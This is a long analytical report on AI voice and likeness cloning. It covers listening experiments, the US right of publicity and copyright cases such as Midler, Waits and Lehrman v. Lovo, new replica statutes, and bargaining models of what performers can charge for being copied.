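Lavan and colleagues compared voice clones with generic AI voices, which ElevenLabs's software had designed without copying a specific person. In their final experiment, 50 British listeners heard 40 real voices, a clone of each and 40 generic voices. They judged the clones human 70 percent of the time and the real voices 72 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They judged the generic voices human only 39 percent of the time.

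When Lavan and colleagues ran these tests in October 2024, copies of real people's voices sounded more natural than generic synthetic voices, which mattered even to buyers who did not care whose voice they were getting. Companies that sell voices for railway announcements therefore have a reason to keep looking for voice donors, although generic voices may now sound as natural. The researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from all the recordings, so listeners had fewer clues than they would in ordinary speech.

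*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) is the largest and newest test of whether listeners hear a cloned voice as the person it copies. It collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 American public figures, taken from interviews and podcasts. Listeners judged a clone and a real recording of its target to be the same person 59 percent of the time. The figure was 69 percent for two real recordings of the same person made on different occasions, and 26 percent for recordings of two different people of the same sex, age group and regional or ethnic accent. The clones' score was therefore about three quarters of the way from the score for different people to the score for the same person.

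Listeners in the study by Barrington and colleagues were probably more accurate because each speaker had made all of their recordings for one dataset, whereas the same person can sound quite different on a podcast and in a television interview.

Results also varied widely around the average. For 26 percent of the pairs that matched a clone with its target, most listeners thought they were hearing two different people. A producer can throw away a bad clone and try again, so the failure rate matters less in a studio than in an experiment or on a platform that makes clones automatically.

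Tang and Groh also mixed each speaker's clone with another speaker's in varying proportions, a test relevant to replicas with several donors. On average, listeners heard the blend as the first speaker 38 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for that speaker's own clone and 27 percent for a clone of someone else.

Very little of this evidence comes from fans. In 78 percent of Tang and Groh's trials, the listener could not name the speaker. People who know a voice well are better at recognising it across different recordings, which could make them quicker to accept a clone or to notice its flaws.

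*Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026) reports two studies that gave artificial characters the cloned voices of people whom listeners knew. The voices reminded listeners of those people, but there was little sign that listeners attributed those people's personalities to the characters. A studio that hires a comedian for her personality as well as her sound may therefore get only part of what it wants from a clone of her voice.

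### Singing and playing

Singing is harder to copy than speech because singers differ in how they slide between notes, breathe and use vibrato, as well as in the basic colour of the voice. Most of the evidence comes from a series of competitions in voice conversion, which changes the voice in a recording of someone singing but keeps the words and the tune.

In the 2023 Singing Voice Conversion Challenge, teams had to make one singer sound like another. The best system sounded as natural as real singing, but listeners matched its output to the target singer only 65 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for real recordings (Violeta, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *An Extensive Analysis of the Singing Voice Conversion Challenge 2025 Evaluation Results*).

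In 2025, the task changed. Teams received a recording by the target singer and had to change the singing technique, for example by adding vibrato, so their systems only had to preserve an identity that was already in the recording. Five systems did as well as real recordings on the singer's identity, but the change in task makes this less of an advance than it appears. Listeners also found identity hard to judge, and matched even the real recordings only about 70 percent of the time.

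The top systems were clearly worse than real singers at technique, scoring about 70 percent for singing style, against 90 percent for real singing. For naturalness, they scored about 3.7 out of 5, against 3.9. They had the most trouble with breathy singing, slides and vibrato. *Not All Deepfakes Are Created Equal* (2025) describes the best singing clones as "virtually indistinguishable" from authentic recordings, but it makes this claim while introducing software that identifies singers, and doesn't present it as the result of a listening test.

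Voice conversion still requires a human singer to perform the song first. A producer could hire an unknown singer and have the software change the voice to the star's. The singer would do much the same job as a sound-alike but without needing to sound like the star, so many more people could compete for the work.

There seem to be no comparable tests of one instrumentalist's playing. In *Echoes of Humanity* (2025), listeners who compared an AI song with a very similar human one could tell which was which. But the AI songs were generic, not attempts to copy a particular guitarist or drummer.

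### Whether buyers pay less for a known copy

In all these tests, the judges are not told where the work came from, but buyers often know. Rosen remarked in 1981 that most people would struggle to hear more than minor differences between first-rank and second-rank soloists in a blind hearing, although the first rank earned far more. Human rivals could nearly pass such a test long before machines could, but that did not close the gap in earnings.

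When asked directly, most people say they value human work more. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay extra for it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 565 people rated the same paintings lower for beauty, novelty and meaning if they were told AI had made them.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, ran the experiment closest to copying one person. They had GPT-4 write a short story in the style of Jason Brown, a living American author, and gave it to 654 readers along with a short biography of him. Half of the readers were told that ChatGPT had written the story, and the rest were left to assume that Brown had.

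The story broke off in the middle. To read the rest, people could offer part of a 50-cent bonus or up to six minutes of typing work. The researchers then drew an amount at random, and anyone who had offered at least that much gave up the drawn amount and read on. Under this rule, people gain nothing by misstating how much they would give.

Readers who knew about the AI rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower and found it less authentic and more predictable. But they offered nearly as much work to finish it, and almost exactly as much money, with a difference of 0.2 cents, or about 1 percent. Even among the 37 percent who said they would pay more for human writing, the label did not significantly change what they offered.

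Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, found much the same in an experimental market for simple computer games with 1,025 participants. Buyers offered 6.8 cents more for games designed by AI when they did not know who had designed them, and 6.0 cents more when they did. The gap between those two premiums was well within chance. But the human designers were anonymous, so no buyer was choosing between a machine and a person they admired.

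Some evidence conflicts with this. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (McGurk and Khachaturov, 2026) cites auction experiments by Mandel and Imas in which people bid less for artworks they believed involved AI, and even slight involvement lowered bids a lot. The results may differ because people often buy an artwork to own something a particular person made, whereas Abel and Johnson's readers were paying to find out how a story ended.

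I don't think Abel and Johnson's result shows that a famous name is worth nothing. Most of their readers had probably never heard of Brown before reading his biography, so they lacked the shared knowledge that makes fans loyal in Adler's theory. They had also read half the story before making an offer, and a label might put off more people when they are deciding whether to start. A better test would offer fans a new book by their favourite author and a labelled imitation of it at different prices. None of these experiments did that, and none tested a copy that the author had approved.

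A lower price could matter more to a reader than a label saying that AI wrote the book. Suppose a novel is worth $15 to her and costs $12, so she gains $3 by buying it. If the label cuts the novel's value to her by a third, to $10, but the AI version costs $2, she gains $8. Chakrabarty and colleagues make the same point about cheap AI books.

Many buyers will never see a label saying that a machine made the work. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people tend to credit the art they like to human artists, whoever or whatever made it. A seller with a good copy therefore has a reason not to disclose how it was made.

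### From excerpts to whole works

A reader can recognise an author's style in 450 words, but a novel also needs a plot, characters who develop and some consistency over tens of thousands of words. Chakrabarty and colleagues used short excerpts partly because they thought the models of the time could not produce all this alone. Dhillon said in the University of Michigan interview that he was fairly confident models could also imitate style in longer work, but that coherence was a bigger challenge. He thought the most realistic method was for a writer to redirect the model and edit its output scene by scene.

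Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) address the problem of length directly in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*. They trained a model to expand a short prompt into increasingly detailed plans and finally into the full text of a human-written book. They report that this made its prose less like a chatbot's and more literary. The same method could presumably be applied to one author's books, although few authors have written enough to provide many complete examples.

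If a human editor has to keep the book coherent, the model does not replace everyone involved in writing it. It lets someone with a good sense of plot, who could never have imitated the author's prose, produce a passable new novel in that style. The author could also use the model this way and publish more often.

Tests on short excerpts are a much better guide to some kinds of work than to others. A line of video-game dialogue or a station announcement lasts about as long as the clips in the voice experiments, so listeners were judging something close to the finished product. An audiobook runs for hours, while the longest clip that Barrington and colleagues tested lasted less than a minute, and they found that people were better at telling real voices from clones in longer clips.

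## Who owns a voice, a likeness or a style in law

Copied voices are already good enough for short jobs such as game dialogue, so what a performer earns from a copy of her voice depends on who may use it. In the worked example of a superstar market, a star could gain from a perfect copy of herself if she controlled it, but earned nothing if anyone could use it for free. Her close rival was worse off in both cases. A legal right to one's own voice can therefore let a performer sell a copy that would otherwise compete with her, but it benefits only the person the copy resembles.

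In the United States, the main right of this kind is the *right of publicity*, which lets people control the commercial use of their name, voice or likeness. It comes from state law and varies by state. Judges worked out how far it covers voices in lawsuits about human imitators, long before voice cloning was possible.

### Singers hired to sound like someone else

In the mid-1980s the advertising agency Young & Rubicam made nineteen television commercials for Ford with popular songs of the seventies. As Judge Noonan (1988) recounts in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.*, the agency tried to hire the original singers, failed in ten cases, and used sound-alikes for those. Bette Midler's manager turned the job down as soon as he heard it was a commercial. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had sung backup for Midler for ten years, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as she could. Many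 of Hedwig's friends thought they were hearing Midler.

The agency had paid for the right to use the song. California's publicity statute didn't help Midler either, because it covers the use of a person's voice, and the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's. The federal appeals court still sent the case to trial under California's judge-made law, holding that sellers commit a wrong if they deliberately imitate a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. Noonan reasoned that the agency would not have gone to such trouble over a voice with no value, and he valued Midler's at what the market would have paid her to sing. A jury awarded her $400,000 in 1989, and the Supreme Court let the award stand, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court Upholds Midler Copycat Ruling* (1992).

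Tom Waits, a gravelly-voiced singer who publicly refused to do commercials, won a larger sum. Judge Boochever (1992), in *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc.*, describes how an agency modelled a Doritos radio advertisement on a Waits song that makes fun of advertising. It hired Stephen Carter, a Dallas musician who had spent over ten years perfecting his Waits imitation. The musical director warned Carter that he might lose the job for sounding too much like Waits. The agency also recorded a safer version with another singer, but Frito-Lay chose Carter's after the agency promised to cover any damages.

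After the appeal, Waits kept $2.375 million in damages, plus his lawyers' fees. Only $100,000 of the damages was for the market price of his services. The jury added $200,000 for distress, $75,000 for harm to his reputation and future fees, and $2 million to punish the companies. If the jury had awarded only the market price, the advertisers would have had little reason to respect a refusal, because they would have paid roughly what they would have paid a willing singer, and only if they were caught and sued.

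The jury had to find that people familiar with Waits's voice believed he had sung the advertisement. It was not enough for Carter to remind them of Waits, because the law protects a voice but not a singing style. This standard is demanding for a voice clone, since listeners in Tang and Groh's test often thought a clone and its target were two different people.

The voice also had to be widely known. Frito-Lay argued that only music insiders and a small band of loyal fans knew Waits. Boochever rejected this and approved a looser test, under which a large number of people across a relatively large area must know the voice. A singer can pass without being a superstar, but most working performers can't be sure they would. Neither ruling settles whether it would be enough for thousands of passengers to recognise a railway announcer's voice without knowing her name.

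Both cases also concerned advertisements, in which a famous voice seems to recommend a product. A replica more often takes over the performance itself. *How the Right of Publicity, Privacy, and Personhood Should Guide Judicial Skepticism*, a law student's article (Mundy-Jackson, 2026), describes the legal scholar Michael Madow's well-known account of how celebrity makes money, which lists information about the star's life, merchandise, and appearances in advertising. Mundy-Jackson points out that an actor's performance in a film does not fit neatly into any of these categories.

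An older case dealt more directly with the economic harm of being replaced. The comic actor Bert Lahr sued a cleaning-products company for using an imitation of his voice for a cartoon duck. In 1962 a federal appeals court allowed his claim to go ahead because the imitation might have saturated his audience and shrunk his market. Noonan found no such harm to Midler, because she didn't do commercials and so wasn't competing with the people who made the one that imitated her. Her claim succeeded because the agency had taken part of her identity, even though she hadn't shown that she had lost work.

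The rulings hurt some other performers. Hedwig, a near rival of Midler's, was hired because Midler had said no, and Carter was hired because he could sound like a singer known to refuse commercials. *Midler* made such work legally risky in California. Strong rights for the person imitated can mean less work for people who imitate for a living, even when no machine is involved.

Instrumentalists also tested this idea. The guitarist Carlos Santana sued Miller Beer over an advertisement with a sound-alike version of his "Black Magic Woman", the Los Angeles Times reported. He settled out of court, so the case produced no ruling on whether a guitarist's sound deserves the protection that Midler's voice received.

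### What copyright leaves free

Copyright protects a particular text or recording, but not a manner of writing or singing. Under section 114(b) of the US Copyright Act, the owner of the copyright in a recording can stop others from duplicating or remixing its actual sounds, but not from making a new recording that imitates them, however closely. A voice replica that reads a new script produces new sounds, so this exception covers its output just as it covers a human impressionist's.

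Rights in a recording often do not help the performer, because a record company usually owns them. The drummers behind some famous samples went unpaid for this reason.

Singers have also failed to protect performances closely linked with them. Nancy Sinatra sued the tyre company Goodyear over commercials that used "These Boots Are Made for Walkin'" with singers who allegedly imitated her, and lost because the company had paid for the song and its arrangement. Astrud Gilberto argued that her recording of "The Girl from Ipanema" worked as her trademark. According to *Can Distinctiveness of Musical Identity be Protected under U.S. Law?* (2007), an article from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, the court thought that trademark protection for a "signature performance" was conceivable but would need new legislation. Recognising it under existing law would let singers sue companies that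 had licensed every known copyright in the work.

Writers have even less legal protection for their style than singers have for their voices. Copyright does not forbid new passages in an author's style, like those in the author-imitation experiment, as long as they don't reproduce protected text. A publisher that put Margaret Atwood's name on a machine-written book in her style without her consent would clearly be in legal trouble. If the publisher left her name off, Atwood could not rely on a right in her prose style comparable to Midler's right in her voice. Protecting the name but not the style fits Adler's theory of stardom quite well, since a famous author's name is worth more than her style, but it does little for a writer whose work readers like but whose name few of them know.

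### Two working voice actors against Lovo

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, New York voice actors with steady careers but no great fame, sued Lovo, a company that sold computer-generated voices by subscription. Their lawsuit tested how the law treats performers like them. In July 2025 Judge Oetken (2025), in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.*, decided which of their claims could go forward. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' account is true, so the facts here are their allegations.

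A Lovo employee and one of the company's founders, buying anonymously on the freelance website Fiverr, paid the actors Lehrman $1,200 and Sage $400 for recordings. They told Lehrman that his were for internal academic research, and Sage that hers were test scripts for radio advertisements. Both actors asked for and received assurances about further use. In 2023 they heard what sounded like Lehrman narrating a podcast and traced the voice to Lovo, which was selling clones of both actors' voices under the names "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman".

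| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Survived | The Fiverr messages plausibly set limits on use |
| New York publicity statute | Survived | "Voice" includes a recognisable clone |
| New York consumer protection law | Survived | Lovo promised customers commercial rights it may not have had |
| Copyright in Sage's own recording | Survived | Lovo played part of it to investors |
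| Copyright, training the software | Dismissed, with permission to try again | The complaint did not explain what training involved |
| Copyright, the clones' output | Dismissed | Section 114(b) permits imitation |
| Federal trademark law, false association | Dismissed | The voices were the product, not a sign of who made it |
| Federal trademark law, false advertising | Dismissed | Lovo openly marketed the voices as clones |
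| Fraud | Dismissed | It repeated the contract claim and identified no recoverable loss |

The trademark claim failed because Lehrman's clients paid for his voice as a service, not because the voice lacked fame. Oetken compared the case with one about a calendar containing photographs of the baseball player Babe Ruth. Ruth was famous, but the photographs were part of what buyers paid for and did not indicate who had published the calendar.

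Oetken also worried about newcomers to the trade whose voices happen to resemble Sage's. Federal trademark law does not require intent to copy, so on the actors' theory Sage could sue them for using their natural voices. A right to stop every resemblance would let established performers shut out new ones.

New York's publicity statute fit the case much better, because it forbids using a living person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent and does not require the voice to be widely known. Lehrman and Sage only had to be recognisable, and statements from people in the industry were enough to show that for now. Giving the clones invented names did not protect Lovo. A performer who could not win under *Midler* may therefore have a good claim in New York.

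The difference between a recording and a replica also affected the deadline for suing. The statute gives people one year, normally counted from first publication, and Lovo had published the voices well over a year before the suit. But a clone keeps producing new performances, and Oetken thought each one might count as a new publication that restarts the one-year period.

The consumer protection claim could make unlicensed clones less attractive to buyers. Lovo had told subscribers they could use its voices commercially, but Oetken concluded that the subscribers might be liable under New York law. A podcast company that knows this should pay less for a voice of doubtful origin, or ask for proof of consent. The fraud ruling, however, shows that victims may recover little for lost work, because New York limits fraud damages to what they lost in the transaction itself. This excludes the jobs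 that a clone might take in later years.

Lehrman and Sage filed a new version of their training claim on 31 July 2025, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows AI lawsuits. That September, Lovo asked the court to dismiss the claim again in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Lovo then went bankrupt, and Oetken paused the case in May 2026, less than three weeks before a hearing on the motion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026). The two actors hoped to represent every performer whose voice Lovo had used. But Lovo put its assets at $245,224, about a tenth of what Waits won for a single radio advertisement, so even a clear legal right would probably bring the performers little money.

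Larger defendants that can pay are now in court too. In October 2026 a California judge rejected Google's attempt to end a lawsuit that the former radio host David Greene brought over a voice in NotebookLM (Coats 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*). Google had argued in a demurrer that the complaint failed in law even if its facts were true. The ruling lets Greene continue but does not decide whether Google copied his voice.

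Book narrators and others have sued Google and Meta over the use of their voices to develop AI, and both companies have asked judges to dismiss the suits, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). The singer Jason Isbell and other musicians have brought a proposed class action accusing the music generator Suno of exploiting musicians' identifying attributes, according to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*. These suits raise a harder question than Lovo's clones did, because a system trained on thousands of voices may depend on all of them without sounding like any one, and publicity law has so far protected recognisable people.

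### Statutes written for replicas

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, was an early rewrite of publicity law with AI in mind. It gives every individual, famous or not, a property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness. Its definition of a voice includes a simulation that listeners can readily identify with a particular person. Read literally, that covers a human sound-alike as well as a clone. The Act also allows claims against suppliers of tools whose main purpose is to make unauthorised copies. A record company can sue on behalf of an artist under exclusive contract to it, which helps artists who can't afford a lawsuit and gives the company a say in enforcement.

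California passed two laws in 2024 with different purposes. One of them, AB 2602, protects living performers when they sign contracts. It makes a clause permitting a replica unenforceable if the replica would do work the performer would otherwise have done in person, the contract lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and the performer had neither a lawyer negotiating the replica terms nor a union whose agreement covers them. New York adopted nearly the same rule, and both rules took effect in January 2025.

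The first condition is close to a legal definition of individual substitution. It does not protect an actor who loses a part to a synthetic performer or to a replica of someone else.

AB 1836 protects the heirs of dead performers. For 70 years after the death of a performer whose voice or likeness had commercial value, using a replica of it in a film or recording requires the consent of whoever holds the rights. Anyone who does so without consent owes at least $10,000, with exceptions for uses such as news, parody and documentaries. The law gives families an asset they can sell, and living actors may have to compete for parts with licensed replicas of dead stars.

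Members of Congress have tried to replace this patchwork with a national right. Their NO FAKES bill, as reintroduced in April 2025, would cover realistic replicas of anyone's voice or visual likeness and require online platforms to remove unauthorised ones after a complaint. Denmark's government proposed in 2025 to put similar protection in copyright law. Under its proposal, anyone could object to the sharing of realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice, and performers would have a separate right against imitations of their performances. The protection would last until 50 years after death, with exceptions for satire and parody.

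### Harm from a flood of competing works

Since writers can't sue over style, they have sued AI companies for copying their books to train models. The companies argue that this copying is fair use, an exception in US law that depends partly on harm to the market for the original. That harm normally comes from a substitute for one work, as when a chatbot supplies so much of a novel's text that nobody needs to buy the book. In *market dilution*, by contrast, a large number of new works in the same category lowers the original's sales, even though none of them copies it closely.

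In June 2025, two federal judges in the same California district disagreed about market dilution within days of each other. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup compared the authors' complaint to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing books. He held that copyright does not protect authors from that sort of competition.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria thought AI training was a poor comparison to teaching, because a teacher does not give one person the means to produce countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the usual time. He wrote that market dilution would often defeat a claim of fair use, but he ruled for Meta because the thirteen authors in the case had presented no meaningful evidence of it. He doubted that AI novels would much affect Agatha Christie's sales, and was more concerned that they might keep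 the next Agatha Christie from finding readers. This fits the economics of newcomers, who need a first audience before fame can protect them.

The US Copyright Office had agreed with Chhabria a month earlier, in a report on AI training, while acknowledging that the question was new. It went further on style, counting as market harm the competition from works that resemble an author's manner without copying any text. Neither judge has to follow the other's ruling, and no court has to follow the Office's opinion. Anthropic settled *Bartz* later in 2025 for $1.5 billion, over pirated copies of books it had downloaded, so no appeals court could rule on dilution in that case.

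Market dilution is the concept in copyright law closest to occupational substitution, because the harm falls on a whole category of work. But only people who own copyright in the training material can sue. A romance novelist whose books were never used for training gets nothing, even if her sales fall as much as those of a rival whose books were used. A session player who never owned the recordings can't sue either.

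Proof is also likely to be difficult. Blind tests of readers' preferences, such as the author-imitation experiment, show that AI could flood the market with acceptable books. A court would also want evidence that sales fell in the categories where AI books appeared, and that AI caused the fall.

### Whether people should be able to sell the right

A right to one's voice sells for more if its owner can promise it to a single buyer. The American right of publicity began with a dispute over such a promise. In *Haelan Laboratories v. Topps*, one chewing-gum company sued to stop another from using a baseball player's picture, and in 1953 a federal appeals court recognised the right. The player was not a party, but he had an interest in the outcome because an exclusive licence would have sold for less if courts would not enforce it.

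In *The Inalienable Right of Publicity* (2012), the legal scholar Jennifer Rothman objected to making the right transferable because people could then lose it. If someone else owns a performer's identity, they can use the law that was meant to protect her to control her. Oetken raised a similar worry in the Lovo case. The explorer Jacques Cousteau assigned his intellectual property to the Cousteau Society, which later stopped his granddaughter from using his name and likeness in her own business. In another case, a judge ordered a social media influencer to hand over her accounts to a company that had bought the trademark rights in her name, although an appeals court partly reversed that order.

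Broad transfers of publicity rights are already routine in some contracts. Mundy-Jackson reports that contestants on *America's Got Talent* sign these rights away forever, including for media that do not exist yet. Nearly all of them will remain unknown, so contestants have little reason or power to fight the clause. The few who become famous will have given up control over copies of themselves before anyone knew what those copies were worth.

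The law can limit licences without banning them. The NO FAKES bill, as reintroduced in 2025, would stop living people from transferring the right to control digital replicas of their voice and likeness. They could still license it for up to ten years at a time, in a signed document with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. A performer who became a star during the licence could negotiate new terms when it expired. But a studio will pay less today for ten years of use than for permanent use, which matters to somebody who needs the money now. Tennessee instead made the right freely assignable.

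Mundy-Jackson wants courts to go further and refuse to enforce perpetual licences for AI-generated performances until legislators have approved them. Mundy-Jackson argues that a replica that can be made to say anything, forever, involves the person as well as the person's property, even when both sides bargain as equals. A retired actor who wants to sell such a licence to provide for her family would have reason to object.

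The California and New York contract rules are weaker than either proposal. A clause fails only if all three conditions hold, so one that allows a replica forever and for any purpose can still be enforceable if a lawyer negotiated it clearly for the performer. A union can take the lawyer's place only if its agreement covers replicas, so union consent rules are part of the legal protection. Freelancers hired through a website, as Lehrman and Sage were, usually have neither a lawyer nor a union, and their protection depends on whether the contract described the intended uses specifically enough.

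## What one worker can charge for being copied

Performers who can lawfully refuse to be copied still have to agree a price with whoever wants the copy. Some unions have negotiated minimum fees, but most people who sell a copy of themselves settle the fee one deal at a time. It then depends on how each side would fare without a deal. Economists often model this with a formula that builds on work by the mathematician John Nash in 1950:

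pay = o + β(V − T − o).

V is what the producer gains from the deal before paying the worker, T is the producer's fallback, and o is the worker's outside option. The expression in brackets is what the two gain together by agreeing. The worker receives o plus a share β of that joint gain, which is one half if the two bargain on equal terms.

Suppose a cartoon with a certain actor in the lead is worth 100 to a producer. With a near rival in the part, the producer would have 60 left after paying the rival. The actor could earn 10 elsewhere in the same time. A deal between them therefore creates a joint gain of 100 − 60 − 10 = 30. If β is 0.5, the actor gets half of that gain on top of the 10 she could earn elsewhere, so she is paid 25. She and the producer are each 15 better off than without the deal.

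Now suppose the producer has a replica of her voice and may use it without asking. A cartoon made with it would bring in 85 after costs. The joint gain from hiring her falls to 5, and her pay falls to 12.5. Having the replica available halves her fee even if the producer never uses it. If the replica would bring in 90, hiring her creates no joint gain, and above 90 the producer does better without her.

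If the producer needs her consent, the replica no longer counts as a fallback, so T goes back to 60 and she can sell a licence to use it. An authorised copy should be worth more than an unauthorised one, because she can help to make it and the producer can put her name on the poster. If it is worth 95 and granting the licence costs her 1 in time and trouble, the joint gain is 95 − 60 − 1 = 34. She receives her cost plus half the gain, which is 1 + 17 = 18.

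| Situation | V | T | Cost to the actor | Pay | Her net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She records the part, no replica exists | 100 | 60 | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| She records the part, producer may use a replica freely | 100 | 85 | 10 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| She licenses a replica, consent required | 95 | 60 | 1 | 18 | 17 |

The licence fee is lower than the recording fee, but she gains more from it and keeps her time free. She can also sell licences to several producers, whereas she could record for only one at a time. If five producers who don't compete with one another each buy a licence, she gains 85.

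This result depends heavily on the licence costing her only 1. If it costs her more than 5, the joint gain drops below 30 and both sides would do better with a recording session. Her cost could easily be that high if the copy replaces sessions she would have recorded later, or if it is used to say something that damages her reputation.

A buyout, a single payment for unlimited later use, is riskier still. Suppose the producer plans ten cartoons, and licences sold one at a time would bring the worker 180. An offer of 50 for permanent rights is twice the 25 for a session, but 130 less than she would earn from the licences. If she accepted, she couldn't recover the loss later, because the producer would have a fallback of 95 for every new cartoon and no reason to hire her again.

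If a second producer with the same figures wants her for the same days, bidding between them could raise her pay for a session from 25 to 40, which would give her the entire joint gain. Above 40, the near rival becomes the better choice for both producers.

### Skill that no longer leaves with the worker

Workers can often renegotiate a bad deal by threatening to quit, because nobody can use their skill without them. Hart and Moore (1991) built a theory of lending on this fact in *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital*. In their model, an entrepreneur borrows money to buy equipment. If he quits, the lender can seize the equipment but can't make him work.

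In the paper's example, the business earns 10 in each period if the entrepreneur runs it, and the equipment is worth nothing without him. He can credibly agree to keep 2 and hand over 8 for one period, because the lender can seize that period's takings if he doesn't pay. He can't credibly promise the same for two periods, because at the start of the second he could quit and renegotiate his wage from 2 to 5. The bargaining formula also gives 5 when V is 10 and both sides' alternatives are zero. Lenders who foresee this lend less, so some profitable projects never get funded.

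The calculation would change if the lender also owned a copy of the entrepreneur that could earn 9 without him. The lender would not settle for less than 9, so the entrepreneur could get at most 1 by quitting and would do better to keep his wage of 2. The copy makes part of his skill something that somebody else can own and seize, like equipment.

That weakens a worker after she signs, but it could help her beforehand. A young singer who pledged a replica as security might get a loan that no lender would make on her promise to keep singing. If she later became famous, though, she would have much less power to renegotiate.

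Hart and Moore's bargaining game also suggests that a poor copy may not lower the worker's pay. After the entrepreneur quits in the final period, the lender can either take what the assets earn without him or wait for a last round, in which each side is equally likely to make the offer. Whoever makes it can keep nearly all of the 10, so waiting is worth 5 to the lender. If a replica would earn only 4, the lender does better by waiting, and the entrepreneur still gets 5. Under the formula, the same replica would cut his pay to 3.

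The formula fits better if the producer can use the copy while the two sides are still negotiating. A studio that can keep releasing episodes with a replica during a pay dispute, for example, loses little by waiting. Hart and Moore's game fits better if the studio can use the replica only after breaking with the actor for good.

### When any donor will do

A worker's right to refuse covers only copies of that worker. In the cartoon example, if the near rival licensed her own replica cheaply, the producer's fallback would rise from 60 to 75 and the star's licence fee would fall from 18 to 10.5, even though nobody had copied the star.

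Donors to a generic model have especially little bargaining power because the producer can easily replace them. A railway that wants a pleasant announcer can use any other acceptable voice. Suppose one donor's recordings are worth 100 to the producer, and supplying them costs the donor 1. If a deal with the next donor would leave the producer with 98, the first donor can expect a fee of only 1.5.

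The fee also does not depend on how much the model harms other workers. Suppose any one of 1,000 narrators could supply the recordings for a generic voice. Recording costs the donor 1. Once the voice is on sale, every narrator loses work worth 6, whoever the donor was. The voice is worth 2,000 to the company that builds it and costs the narrators 6,000 in total.

A narrator who believes somebody else will sign expects to lose 6 in work anyway, so she'll accept any fee above the 1 that covers her recording. If she thinks nobody else will sign, she'll want at least 7, to cover both the recording and the lost work. Even then, the company pays 7 for a signature that costs the other 999 narrators a total of 5,994.

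*Contracting with Externalities* (Segal 1999) analyses deals of this kind, in which one party, the principal, makes offers to many people whose decisions affect one another's welfare. The principal has to pay each person only enough to leave them as well off as if they alone had refused, so anything that makes refusing less attractive adds to the principal's profit. When each deal harms the people who refuse, the principal tends to make more deals than would be best for all the parties together.

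The company can exploit this by signing two narrators, even though it needs only one set of recordings. If each expects the other to sign, neither can save her own work by refusing, so both will settle for just over 1. The company then pays about 2 in total, instead of the 7 it would have paid to sign one narrator alone.

The trick fails if each narrator expects the other to refuse. Segal notes that such games can have several stable outcomes, but his main conclusions still hold when the signers coordinate on the one they prefer. In the example, that coordination would raise the fee from about 1 to 7, still far below 6,000. *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (Segal, 2003) later examined the case where the principal can't steer people's expectations or offer them different terms. The effects depend on how eager people are to trade, and narrators become more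 eager once they believe others have signed.

One of Segal's examples is the "yellow dog" contract, in which a worker promised not to join a union. Each promise weakened the union for everybody, but the employer had to compensate only the worker who made it.

A union that bargained for all 1,000 narrators would count all their losses, so it would refuse anything below 6,001, and a company that stood to gain 2,000 would drop the project. If the voice were worth 10,000, the formula would give the narrators about 8,000, or 8 each. But the union can get this only if the company can't find a voice elsewhere. One willing donor outside the union, such as a railway employee with a clear voice, would bring the fee back down to almost nothing.

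These calculations leave out listeners, who might gain a great deal from cheaper narration. Segal warns that a deal that is inefficient for the contracting parties isn't necessarily bad for society if it also affects other people. The fee is too low to compensate the narrators for their loss, but building the voice could still benefit society overall.

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, reached a similar result for personal data. In their opening example, a platform values information about each of two users at 1. The first user values her privacy at one half, so she will sell. If the two users are very alike, her data reveal nearly everything about the second user, who then has no reason to hold out for a high price. Once he sells, his data reveal nearly everything about her too, so the platform can buy both sets of data for almost nothing.

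The price falls further as the correlation ρ between the two users rises. In the simplest version of the example, where the data describe each user exactly, a user who values her privacy at v will accept v(1 − ρ²) if the other user is selling. If v is 0.5, her price falls to 0.375 at a correlation of 0.5 and to 0.095 at a correlation of 0.9. A donor's signature output corresponds to the part of her data that cannot be inferred from anyone else's. A typical announcer is therefore far more exposed to the price collapse than a singer whom no other recordings resemble.

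Two other assumptions matter. The platform makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, so users start with no share of the joint gain. People also differ in how much they value privacy, which causes much of the waste. If neither user values privacy at more than 1, selling both sets of data is efficient, and the low price only moves money from the users to the platform.

Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms doesn't correct the low prices. They propose that an intermediary remove whatever one person's data reveal about others before passing the data on. That could protect privacy, but it wouldn't help announcers much, because the railway wants to buy what they have in common.

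### Prices and terms on record

In 2023 the musician Grimes offered a 50–50 split of royalties to anyone who made a successful song with an AI version of her voice, according to Scientific American's *Jake Paul's Sora Stunt Previews Risks and Rewards of a Deepfake Marketplace*. The offer splits all the royalties evenly, rather than only the gain from using her voice. A songwriter who would earn 100 with her voice and 60 with another singer's would keep only 50 after paying her, so he should turn the offer down. The offer suits songwriters whose songs would earn less than half as much without her voice, most of whom are probably unknown.

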